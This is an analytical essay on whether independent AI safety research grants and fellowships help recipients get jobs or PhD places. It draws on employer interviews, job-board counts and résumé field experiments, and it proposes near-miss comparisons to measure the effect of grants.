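Employers also told MATS that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to show who could work independently and who did well only under close supervision. A year alone on a grant should be a better test, but nobody observes the work. An employer who sees only the finished paper can't tell how the grantee chose the question, how long they spent on dead ends, or how much help they had.

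Some interviewees wanted each fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering speed, communication, independence and "research taste" (the ability to pick promising questions). They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A funder that follows its grantees as closely as BlueDot does could write similar evaluations for its grantees.

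Labs and safety organizations want people who can navigate a large shared codebase and coordinate with other teams, and these skills are hard to learn alone. According to MATS Research, frontier companies separate safety research from the work of building safety measures into products, and they fill the product jobs largely with engineers they already employ. Grantees applying from outside therefore compete mainly for the research jobs.

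AI has also made a finished project weaker evidence of a person's skill. Some teams at frontier companies told MATS that the way they work had "completely changed" in three years because they now hand whole features to AI agents. Senior engineers got more out of these agents than juniors, who often accepted bad code. The organizations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. A coding agent can now build much of what Jay Bailey built during his 2022 grant, so the same projects would impress an employer less today, even if someone learned just as much from them.

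Employers still mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an established research program. Most of the technical organizations expected demand to shift within two years toward people who can invent new lines of research, which would suit independent researchers with their own ideas. When a reader asked whether such jobs would appear, John Teichman, who had conducted the interviews, replied that he had not formally checked MATS's 2024 predictions, but that they seemed to have been right in direction. Planning a grant around this forecast is a considerable risk.

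Teichman presented his findings as impressions from interviews and did not say how many people held each view. MATS also has an interest in the result, since its mentors supply the references employers say they want. The preference is unsurprising, though, because an employer who doesn't know the applicants has good reason to trust someone who has seen them work.

### When reviewers don't recognize the signals

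Career changers face a further problem if the people who read their applications don't understand their experience. Another set of interviews, published in 2026, covered seven organization leaders or talent specialists and 18 professionals trying to enter AI safety. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as technology, law, government and health care.

Nine candidates did not know which signals mattered to employers, and three organizations admitted they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described questions about applicants' values that in practice rewarded familiarity with the community, such as attending its events, taking part in its programs and knowing its vocabulary. Someone with a decade of experience in product development was told to show initiative by building something, but could not find anyone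 who knew which projects would count.

A grant can help someone get hired if they use the time to meet people and learn what a particular team needs. Guessing what a team needs and building it is riskier, as rmoehn found when he wrote software to impress particular employers.

These interviews probably overstate how badly job searches usually go. Most of the 18 professionals came forward after the interviewers had published an article about problems with hiring, and people who had found work easily had less reason to respond. The interviewers also did not separate people who had found jobs from those still looking. Three people had received career-transition grants or paid fellowships, too few to show how employers viewed the funding. Many of the others wanted jobs in operations, policy or management, where a research project matters less.

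The interviews are more convincing on why reviewers rely on names they know. One organization received 670 applications for a single special-projects position. Accounts of review time ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes per application. At five minutes each, reading all 670 would take about 56 hours. Even in five minutes, a reviewer can do little to find out what an unfamiliar grant was for or whether the unpublished work was good.

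A well-known program saves the reviewer that effort. In a separate forum discussion, someone with a lot of hiring experience recalled hiring at least four people who looked less committed to the field on paper than a typical applicant from MATS. They thought their team might have passed over two or three of them if the résumé reviewer hadn't realized what made them stand out. They said reviewers who see a MATS fellow know what the program is and what doing well there looks like.

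That estimate is nearly direct evidence that good candidates can lose out because of how their experience looks. But it comes from one person and is about people who did get hired, and it doesn't show how often grantees lose out this way.

One organization in the interview study found that candidates with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled. A trial lets grantees show what they learned, but they must first get through the first review of applications.

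### Too little credit or too few jobs

A grantee may keep getting rejected because employers don't value the grant, or because they value it fully but have far more good applicants than jobs. Candidates can seldom find out which. Seven people in the interview study complained about the lack of feedback, and Anthropic gives none on résumés or interviews.

Counts of job postings offer a little evidence. Weronika (2026), a fellow in Constellation's Astra program, analyzed 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board from the three years to March 2026. The board's staff had tagged 1,571 of them as needing research skills.

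| Employer | All postings | Research postings | Research postings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | 645 | 239 | 80 |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 205 | 68 |
| Universities | 229 | 196 | 65 |
| Public institutions | 386 | 186 | 62 |
| Not classified, including many small companies | 1,954 | 745 | 248 |
| Total | 3,654 | 1,571 | 524 |

The UK AI Security Institute posted 117 of the 186 research jobs at public institutions. The labs posted more jobs in information security (314) than in research. A grantee who spent a year on interpretability would not qualify for most of the information security jobs.

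The organizers of a new residency for people who want to run projects estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete one of about 20 research fellowships in 2026. Research postings have averaged 524 a year, so there would be four or five new fellows for each posting, not counting independent grantees, PhD graduates and people who already work in the field.

The ratio is very rough. The fellowships include part-time and policy programs, and some fellows will return to a degree or do a second fellowship. Employers fill some jobs without advertising them, and may hire several people through one posting. A three-year average also hides any recent growth in hiring. On the other hand, many research postings are not meant for people starting their careers.

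AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight AI safety organizations were advertising on June 17, 2026. About four of the jobs (6%) were clearly open to beginners, because the title included a word such as "junior" or "fellow" or the description asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles, and most of the remaining titles did not indicate a level of seniority. Eleven advertisements stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four.

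If the same shares held for the research postings on the 80,000 Hours board, between 31 and 283 a year would be open to beginners, depending on how many of the unclear postings accept them. There would then be between seven and 80 new fellows for each opening. The two sources cover different jobs, so the range is only illustrative, but even seven fellows per opening would mean stiff competition. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* also says that entry-level positions are lacking and that beginners will probably need to build up experience elsewhere first.

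Only some of the hundreds of people who apply for a job are serious competitors. The residency's organizers, who were recruiting for their own program, thought research jobs often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs in the field might attract five or fewer. One hiring manager in the interview study was more positive and routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready for the next stage.

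Suppose a grantee is always one of 20 good candidates for a job, all with an equal chance, and reviewers give the grant full credit. The grantee then has a 5% chance of getting each job, so the shortage of jobs alone would leave 60% of such candidates without an offer after ten applications. If half the reviewers rejected the application because they didn't credit the grant, that share would rise to 78%.

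The stage at which an employer rejects a grantee is a better clue to how it viewed the grant period than the rejection itself. A grantee who reaches a work test or final interview probably got enough credit for the grant period and then lost to another candidate or did badly on the test. Bailey got far in Apollo Research's hiring process before it turned him down. More than half of the MATS alumni who answered the 2024 survey had got past a first round of interviews, though they had the program's name on their CVs. Someone who never gets past the first reading of their application has more reason to suspect their CV.

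The two causes can also reinforce each other. A reviewer with 30 suitable candidates has less need to look into an unusual one than a reviewer with three. Employers could find out how much this matters by having two people screen the same applications, with one seeing the work samples but not the job history. If grantees did much better with the reviewer who couldn't see their job history, their CVs would be part of the problem.

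So far, there is much stronger evidence that entry-level research jobs are scarce than that safety employers hold a past grant against applicants.

### Employers outside AI safety

Grantees who leave the field may apply to employers who have never heard of alignment research. Economists have studied how such employers treat time out of work by sending them fictitious job applications and counting how many lead to an interview request, or "callback".

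Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, sent 12,054 fictitious résumés to 3,040 job openings in sales, customer service and office administration in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. About a quarter of the applicants had a job. The researchers gave the others a current employment gap of random length, between one and 36 months, so differences in callbacks could not come from the long-term unemployed being worse applicants in other ways.

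The callback rate fell from about 7% after one month out of work to about 4% after eight months, a drop of roughly 45%. Longer gaps made little further difference. Applicants with a job got fewer callbacks than those who had just lost one, so employers did not seem to object to unemployment itself.

In a résumé study by Kroft and colleagues, most of the drop in employer callbacks came within the first eight months of unemployment. A six-month grant followed by two months of job hunting also adds up to eight months, but the comparison holds only if the employer ignores the grant. The researchers left the gaps in their résumés unexplained because about 95% of the real résumés they had collected from unemployed people gave no explanation either. A grantee can list a project, a funder and a result for those months.

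The experiment also suggests why explaining a gap should help. The drop was steeper in cities with low unemployment. Where the unemployment rate was about 2.5 percentage points higher, the effect of a longer gap almost disappeared. Kroft and colleagues thought this was consistent with employers taking a long gap as a sign that other firms have already rejected the applicant. Where jobs are scarce, good applicants also stay unemployed for a long time, so employers can infer less from a gap. The difference between cities would be harder to explain if applicants had only lost skills.

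To an employer, a grant is nearly the opposite of an unexplained gap, because it shows that somebody chose the applicant and paid them. The results on gaps apply better to the months after the money runs out. If someone's grant ended in January and they are still looking for work in September, they have an eight-month gap, and an employer may treat it like any other.

*Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps* (Kristal, Nicks and colleagues, 2023), a later British field experiment with 9,022 applications, found a weaker effect and a possible remedy. CVs that listed previous jobs by the number of years worked, instead of by start and end dates, drew about 15% more callbacks than conventional CVs with a gap and about 8% more than conventional CVs without one. These are relative increases, so if conventional CVs with a gap drew 20 callbacks per 100 applications,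 the new format would draw about 23.

Those figures imply that a conventional CV without a gap did only 6–7% better than one with a gap. The Behavioural Insights Team (2021), reporting on what appears to be the same trial, found that this difference was not statistically significant. It noted that earlier studies of unemployment had found otherwise, and that the circumstances of the trial might explain why its result differed.

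Carers, particularly mothers, took most of the career breaks that motivated the British research. Grantees have been working, so leaving out dates may hurt them if they want an employer to notice their research. Listing years of experience instead of dates looks most useful for someone whose grant has little to do with the job, such as a software engineer who can write "backend engineer, six years" and put the alignment project further down.

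An employer who does notice the grant may worry instead that the applicant has spent months without a boss. The closest evidence is about people who founded companies and then applied for ordinary jobs. In *A Founding Penalty*, Kacperczyk and Younkin (2022) combined an experiment using fictitious résumés with a survey of marketing and human resources professionals. Employers considered former founders less suitable and less competent. On the survey's seven-point scale for recommending an interview, former founders averaged 5.40 and non-founders 5.73.

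Having been a founder lowered the recommendation only for male candidates, by about 0.77 points. *A Founding Penalty* attributes the difference to employers not associating women with the entrepreneurial traits they disliked in men. If employers have a similar suspicion of independent researchers, it may not affect all of them equally.

Botelho and Chang (2023), in *The Evaluation of Founder Failure and Success by Hiring Firms*, studied jobs much closer to those a grantee might fall back on. They sent 2,400 applications for entry-level software engineering posts in six US metropolitan areas. Former founders received 43% fewer callbacks than other applicants (about 14% versus 24%).

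The 43% penalty for founders is not a good estimate for grantees. A founder has run a business and might leave to start another, while a grantee has finished a fixed-length research project, which an employer could just as well compare with a short academic contract. But both chose their own work and had no manager. Applicants for ordinary software jobs are therefore probably better off not presenting a six-month grant as a one-person research lab that they founded and directed.

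The penalty also seems to depend on who is hiring. The Strategic Management Society's *Why big businesses struggle to hire entrepreneurs* describes research in which recruiters who hoped to become entrepreneurs were less biased against former founders. Small AI safety organizations are often led by their founders, so they may be more comfortable than large companies with applicants who have worked independently.

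Grantees who had a career before the grant can put that career at the top of their CV, as rmoehn could when he went back to software engineering. People who went straight from university to a grant can't do this, so it hurts them more if an employer doesn't understand what the grant was.

### PhD admissions

The evidence on PhD programs is much thinner. The most detailed case is that of Gabriel Mukobi, whom the LTFF paid $40,680 for the 2023–24 academic year. He told the fund in a progress report that four of the six PhD programs he applied to had accepted him.

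This is an excellent result, because if each program took one applicant in ten, an average applicant to six of them would expect less than one offer. But the grant paid tuition for a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, so admissions committees did not have to decide how to evaluate a year of independent research.

Mukobi was also a strong candidate before the grant. According to Zhang and colleagues, he had perfect grades as a Stanford undergraduate and had already taken six graduate-level courses. He had also done difficult alignment internships, and had started and led Stanford's AI alignment group. The LTFF already knew how well his applications had gone when it chose to highlight his grant from the 141 it paid in that period.

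The grant plausibly helped Mukobi's application. It let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs, and he produced several new publications, which are evidence that universities look for. It is impossible to tell from one case how much this added to an already impressive application.

The LTFF's managers thought he was better at setting his own direction than a typical MATS graduate near the fund's cutoff for a grant. They also saw some advantages in paying for a master's degree over independent research. They expected a master's student to have an easier time personally, because a university provides more social support, and they valued the degree as a credential for a later PhD. Their main reservation was that he might get less mentorship in alignment itself.

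Cecil Abungu's case is more relevant because he began his PhD after a grant-funded year of research. His case and those of the PhD students among MATS's extension fellows show that a period on individual funding does not rule out a PhD, but they don't show whether it helps or hurts an applicant's chances.

Letters of recommendation are probably the biggest problem for a grantee who works alone. PhD programs commonly ask for two or three, preferably from people who have supervised the applicant's research. A former professor may know nothing about the grant period, and a letter from a collaborator who was also a beginner may not carry much weight. A grantee who works with an established researcher can get a letter about the grant period, which might otherwise look empty.

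The academic calendar can also create a gap between a grant and a PhD. Many US programs take applications around December for the following autumn. Someone whose six-month grant ends in June would apply that December and start the next September, almost 15 months after the stipend stopped. Even if the admissions committee valued their research, they would need another grant or a job in the meantime.

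### Making the months readable

"Independent AI alignment research, 2025–26" is a poor CV entry because it omits what the person did, who chose them and whether anything came of it. How much each of these details matters depends on the reader.

Publications help most with labs and universities, where the people deciding can judge them. A short, clear report on a failed experiment is better than an unfinished paper nobody can read. If several people worked on a project, the applicant should say what they did themselves, especially since readers may now wonder how much an AI agent contributed.

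Code is useful to a wider range of employers. Engineers at a software company may have no opinion on sparse autoencoders, but they can see whether a program is well built and whether other people rely on it. Contributing to a shared package such as TransformerLens, as Bloom did, also shows that someone can work in a codebase they did not write, and it shows employers much more than a private folder of course exercises does.

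A named mentor matters most to safety organizations, and to universities if the mentor can write a recommendation letter. A mentor's name alone may get a reviewer's attention, but the mentor needs to have seen enough of the work to answer questions about it. Grantees who can't find a mentor for the whole period could ask an experienced researcher to follow one project from start to finish.

For employers outside the field, a plain job title is probably more useful than the name of a fund they don't know. They can see from "Machine learning researcher (six-month grant)" that the person was working, what kind of work it was and why it ended. The title has to be honest, so BlueDot's grantees, for example, shouldn't list BlueDot as their employer. If someone asked for an anonymous grant, an employer won't find their name in the funder's public records.

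People who spent the whole grant studying have the least to show employers and PhD programs, even if they learned a lot. If they have a month of funding left, they would probably gain more from finishing one small project that an experienced researcher has agreed to look at than from taking another course.

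## Whether the grant made the difference

A grantee who gets a job at a safety organization might have got it without the grant. Funders choose applicants who seem able and determined, and such people often enter a field even if no one pays them to study it first. Skeptics therefore suspect that a high placement rate mostly reflects how well a funder picks people.

Suppose 300 people apply for grants, and 100 of them would be working on alignment two years later with or without the money. The funder is good at identifying these people, and 60 of its 100 grants go to them. Even if the grants have no effect, 60% of grantees will be working on alignment two years later, compared with 40 of the 200 rejected applicants, or 20%. The 40-point difference would come from the funder's choice of applicants, so a donor would be wrong to credit it to the grants.

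One check found 14 of 18 LTFF grantees in relevant work, and 78% of MATS alumni were doing alignment research in 2024, but neither figure shows how many would have done this work anyway. Some of the best-documented grantees looked promising before they were funded. Sean Peters had already published the study that won him his grant, and Gabriel Mukobi had led Stanford's AI alignment group.

Applicants also select themselves. People who write a proposal for six months of alignment research are already more interested in the subject than most engineers, so grantees would be more likely than engineers in general to go on to work in alignment even if the fund chose among applicants at random.

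About 30% of MATS alumni have said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have got into alignment some other way. This argument is weaker for independent grants, because they mostly cover living costs. rmoehn kept trying for four years but gave up after his funding ended.

### Who else would have had the job

When a grantee gets a job in alignment, the grant has added someone to the field only if the grantee would not have got such a job anyway and the employer would not have hired someone equally good instead. If the runner-up was just as good, the grant only changed which of the two works in alignment, which matters little to a donor who wants more research done.

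People deciding whether to apply for a grant can therefore ignore the runner-up and consider only what they would do without the money. Funders need to consider both. Entry-level research jobs are scarce, and when an opening attracts 20 good candidates, the second-best is probably almost as good as the best, so a grant that helps someone get the job may make little difference to the research that gets done.

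The runner-up for a safety job may find another one, and the person who would have had that job may find a third. The field gains a researcher only if this chain ends with someone filling a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. In technical research, it may often end with someone returning to work outside the field, because the shortage of senior mentors described in the forum discussion *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* limits hiring even at organizations with money.

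Grantees who create their own jobs are less likely to displace anyone. Nobody else was about to found Lyptus Research when Peters did, and it then hired Jack Payne. Its donors could have supported another group, though, so the gain is still smaller than it looks.

Employers could help settle the matter by saying, each time they hire someone, what they would have done if that candidate had not applied. 80,000 Hours has come closest to collecting such evidence, reporting 15 headhunting placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired.

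### Seventeen programs without a comparison group

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's talent programs, including MATS, ARENA, AI Safety Camp, BlueDot Impact and Astra. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Programs that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' guesses. Two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, one published its full cost per outcome, and none had announced before a cohort began how it would measure success.

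The auditor sympathized with the programs, most of which last less than six months and have busy staff with no training in evaluation. But by the auditor's count, donors have given them at least $70 million, and most programs already have the scores and contact details of rejected applicants needed for a basic comparison.

The programs with the most money tended to give the least detail. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, stated that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it did not define such roles or say how many graduates the figure was based on. AI Safety Camp, which has run on $300,000 a year or less, commissioned the outside assessment by Holton and Yagudin and published it in full.

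The head of MATS replied that AI Safety Camp had needed the assessment because it was struggling to raise money. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Large donors may therefore know more than the public does, but someone deciding whether to quit a job can't use unpublished results.

His main objection was that the audit had misjudged the purpose of MATS, which is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would have got there eventually. In the program's alumni survey, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

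Grants can be valuable for getting people into the field sooner, even if they don't raise the placement rate. Suppose 75 of 100 grantees are in the field after three years, and so are 75 of 100 similar people without grants, but the grantees started nine months earlier on average. The grants added about 56 years of work. At $50,000 a grant, each added year cost roughly $89,000, which is reasonable for a funder who thinks the next few years matter most. The auditor agreed that time to a first job was worth measuring, and pointed out that it can be measured for rejected applicants too.

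The head of MATS also argued that strong applicants would have gone elsewhere if they had a better option, since the stipend is modest and a job at a good safety organization carries more prestige. This is decent evidence that MATS was their best option at the time. It doesn't show how good their next-best option was, or whether they would have found a job a few months later.

Someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs training camps, raised a different problem with comparing the weakest people accepted to the strongest people rejected. This person expected the best three participants in a cohort of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and the comparison would leave out those three.

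The auditor answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make more difference to applicants near the cutoff. This argument is plausible for getting a job but less so for founding an organization. Marius Hobbhahn has said that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS", and if he is right, that one result could outweigh dozens of ordinary placements. The LTFF also paid Hobbhahn twice in 2022. If each funder claimed Apollo as its own result, a donor adding up their results would count Apollo twice.

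One commenter wanted MATS to choose randomly among its best applicants for a single round, then follow both those it accepted and those it turned down. The head of MATS thought the drawbacks were too great. Mentors are volunteers who pick their own fellows, and good mentors are harder to find than good fellows, so he did not want to waste their time on anyone but the best. He also thought that transformative AI might be only a few years away, while the most important results of a fellowship take six to 18 months to appear.

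Those objections are weaker for independent grants, which take very little of a mentor's time. A fund with 30 similar applicants and money for 20 could choose by lottery and tell everyone in advance. Some people in the discussion thought lotteries were unfair to the top-ranked applicant. Another thought they were fair, arguing that the order of the best applicants is mostly noise.

ML4Good published its own impact assessment shortly after the audit, including a response rate and a full cost per outcome. For its next cohort, ML4Good plans to add a comparison with rejected applicants.

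### People on either side of a cutoff

Without a lottery, evaluators can still learn a good deal from a near-miss comparison, which compares applicants just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. If a funder ranks 200 applicants and funds the top 50, the first and the last probably differ in ability, experience and determination, but numbers 50 and 51 differ by little more than luck. If those just above the cutoff do better over many rounds, the grant is the most likely reason. A fuller version, called a regression discontinuity design, uses every applicant's score to estimate how much outcomes jump at the cutoff.

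*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners of a Dutch research grant with the two highest-ranked losers. The grant, called a Veni, is worth up to about €250,000 and is for people who have recently finished a PhD. The Netherlands' national research funder ranks the applicants by score and funds the highest-ranked.

| What happened later | Just above the cutoff | Just below it |
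|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won a Veni grant collected more than twice as much in later grants as those who narrowly missed, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the Veni itself. Bol and colleagues found no matching jump in publications or citations at the cutoff. They thought later reviewers might have been impressed by the earlier win, or that winners had more time to write a good second proposal.

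Part of the gap arose because fewer near misses than winners applied for a mid-career grant, even though near misses had not left academia or moved abroad more often. Among those who did apply, about 44% of the earlier winners and 25% of the near misses succeeded. If the near misses had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. By this rough calculation, discouragement explains about five of the 16 points.

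An alignment grant might similarly give its holder a credential and a reason to keep applying. But a Veni is a large award that Dutch professors recognize, and its winners already have doctorates. A six-month stipend from a fund the employer has never heard of should impress that employer much less, so the Dutch percentages are a poor forecast for LTFF grantees.

The advantage was smaller in later research. The Research on Research Institute, which studies how science is funded, announced a replication in *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’*. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of early success to bring more success. The replication used 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America.

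Among all applicants, 26% of those who won an early grant later won another, compared with 15% of those who lost. Among the 1,699 people near a cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap of about three points before rounding. Roughly three-quarters of the 11-point gap among all applicants therefore came from differences between the winners and losers themselves. There was also about a 9% probability that the true difference near the cutoff was zero or negative. Most of these funders had no strict cutoff, so the researchers had to estimate where it was.

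A donor who looks at LTFF placement rates sees only the equivalent of the 26%. Nobody knows whether the equivalent of the 18% is far lower or almost the same.

Other near-miss research shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) found that people who narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health received $0.29 million less from the agency over the next five years than narrow winners did. The difference then disappeared, and the near misses went on to outperform the narrow winners, which looks like evidence that failure makes people stronger.

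The RoRI researchers found a similar pattern but doubted this explanation. They compared only people who had applied again, and rejected scientists may have been more likely to reapply if their work was already going well, which would leave the weaker ones out of the sample. An evaluator who compared LTFF grantees with rejected applicants still active in alignment would make the same mistake, because the comparison would omit people whom rejection had driven out of the field.

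Grants can also help some people more than others, which an average doesn't show. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) found that UK applicants who won funding later brought in more research income but had no other overall advantage in academic output. However, women who won improved their citations more than women who did not. Similarly, an alignment grant might do little for an engineer with savings and much more for someone who could not otherwise afford to stop working.

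### How much a rating tells a funder

A near-miss comparison is fair only if people close to the cutoff are alike. Lawrence Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) ends with figures from an anonymous senior researcher, which suggest that experts can barely tell junior alignment researchers apart.

The senior researcher listed 60 junior people, all already motivated by AI safety, whom they had met before 2021. The researcher rated on a ten-point scale how promising each person had seemed at the time and how promising each seemed now. The average rating rose by only 0.05 points, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. If the changes were normally distributed, about a third of the 60 people moved up or down by more than 1.37 points, which is nearly half the width of the 5-to-8 range where most ratings fell.

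The two people who now seemed most promising had first struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average". A fund that supported only people who made the best first impressions could have missed both.

These data are weak. The researcher guessed the early ratings years later and did not take the results too seriously. Someone who knows how a career turned out may also remember a first impression that fits it, and the actual first impressions would then have been even less accurate than the guessed ratings. A fund manager also has a written proposal and references, which should be a better guide than the memory of one meeting.

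MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) provides more systematic evidence, comparing fellows' application data with mentors' later ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 people. The data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings. The analysis describes fine ranking within the top fifth of applicants as "largely guesswork". One coding test predicted admission fairly well but did not predict mentors' later ratings.

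Part of this weakness comes from looking only at people MATS accepted. Height would likewise predict little among a basketball team's players, because the team has already turned away almost everyone short. MATS found that its overall score was useful for screening out the weakest applicants. So a funder can probably tell a strong application from a poor one, but its choices near the cutoff are close to arbitrary.

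This noise in selection should comfort people who narrowly miss a grant, and it makes them a good comparison group for people who get one. MATS could start with its summer 2026 program, comparing the about 120 applicants who received offers with the about 63 others on the waiting list. It would need to keep track of anyone it later admitted from the list.

Chan also had a more personal reason for writing about noisy evaluations. He had met several people who gave up on AI safety after a program such as SERI MATS rejected them. OpenAI had twice rejected him for an internship without an interview, but he went on to work at several alignment organizations. These cases suggest a limit of near-miss comparisons, which measure the difference in outcomes between people who were narrowly accepted and people who were narrowly rejected. If rejection drives people away from the field, some of that difference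 reflects harm from the rejection rather than benefit from the grant. A funder could remove that part with little effort by telling rejected applicants how close they came.

### What a comparison would cost and could detect

In an invented example, a fund compares 100 people it paid with 100 applicants it narrowly rejected. Two years after its decisions, 75% of the grantees and 60% of the rejected applicants have relevant positions. That gap of 15 percentage points would be a good result for a few months' pay.

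The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 28 percentage points, so the grants might have made almost no difference or nearly twice the difference observed. If each group had 30 people and the percentages were the same, the interval would run from about -8 to 38 points, and the fund could not be confident that its grants had helped.

If the true gap is 15 points, a comparison with 30 people in each group has only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To raise that chance to 80%, the fund would need about 150 people in each group. To detect a true gap of five points, it would need nearly 1,500 in each group, far more people than the LTFF ever supported. Programs would have to pool their data to find an effect that small, and they would then learn little about any single program. A small comparison that finds no significant difference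 doesn't prove that grants don't work.

The gap also changes the cost per placement. At $50,000 a grant, the fund has spent $5 million, or about $67,000 for each of the 75 placements. But 60 of those people would probably have found positions anyway. Dividing the total by the other 15 gives about $333,000 per additional placement. At the two ends of the interval, the cost would be about $180,000 or $2.3 million.

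If equally good candidates would otherwise have filled half of those 15 posts, the cost per person added to the field doubles to about $667,000. But the calculation leaves out any benefit from people entering the field sooner, doing better research, or founding organizations that hire others.

Near misses who find money elsewhere would make the grants look less effective than they are. If 20 of the 100 got a similar grant from another fund, a 15-point gap would mean that a grant raises a person's chances by about 19 points. This is a serious problem in alignment because people often apply to several funders. Joseph Bloom, for example, relied on at least four.

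### The grants the LTFF put on hold

The LTFF's records may already identify people who narrowly missed getting an independent grant. The fund rated applications numerically, and the grants it put on hold in mid-2023 were roughly the lowest-rated 40% of those that met its standard for funding. The people affected had applied for the same kind of support as its grantees. Nobody at the fund seems to have proposed studying them, so the comparison that follows is only a suggestion.

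An evaluator could compare applicants just above the cutoff for immediate payment with those just below it, who were put on hold. Bergal and colleagues expected to fund several of the applicants on hold once the LTFF had raised more money. Leaving those people out would bias the result, since the managers presumably paid their favorites first. The evaluator should keep everyone in their original group and record who eventually got money, from the LTFF or anyone else.

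The main difficulty is that the number of people is too small. The fund made about 20 grants a month between January 2022 and April 2023. At that rate, a three-month hold would have affected about 25 grants, including some to organizations and some for work on pandemics. A comparison this small could detect only a very large effect.

The evaluator could study a larger group by using the higher standard that the fund adopted at the end of 2022. If the fund made about 220 grants earlier that year, roughly 60 of them (28%) would have missed the new standard. In 2023 the fund was receiving about 90 applications a month, and it presumably rejected applicants with the same ratings as those 60. The evaluator could match the two groups by rating and type of proposed work.

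Comparing people who received grants in 2022 with people who missed out in 2023 would mix the effect of the grant with the effect of the year. The 2023 group looked for work after FTX had collapsed, but also when governments were starting to hire for AI safety. To allow for this, the evaluator could compare highly rated applicants from the two years, because the fund paid them in both. If those from 2023 found jobs five percentage points more often than those from 2022, the evaluator could add about five points to the apparent benefit of the 2022 grants.

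The ratings might also mean different things in the two years. The fund's managers changed, and two managers can give an application the same score for different reasons. If several managers rated the same application, the spread of their scores would show how much they agreed.

The best outcome to measure would be paid work or a PhD place in AI safety, along with its start date, to show whether a grant helped someone get there sooner. To avoid counting too generously, the evaluator should publish the definition before seeing any results, and whoever looks up the careers should not know which applicants were funded. Searching LinkedIn would be easy, but former grantees may be easier to find there than people who never entered the field, so the evaluator should also email both funded and unfunded applicants.

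Applicants gave the LTFF their details to get a funding decision, so EA Funds would need their consent or another sound legal basis to use those details for research, and it should publish only totals. No outsider has the ratings, so EA Funds would have to run the study itself or appoint someone it trusts with the files. The fund is closing, and the people who remember what the ratings meant are moving on to other work.
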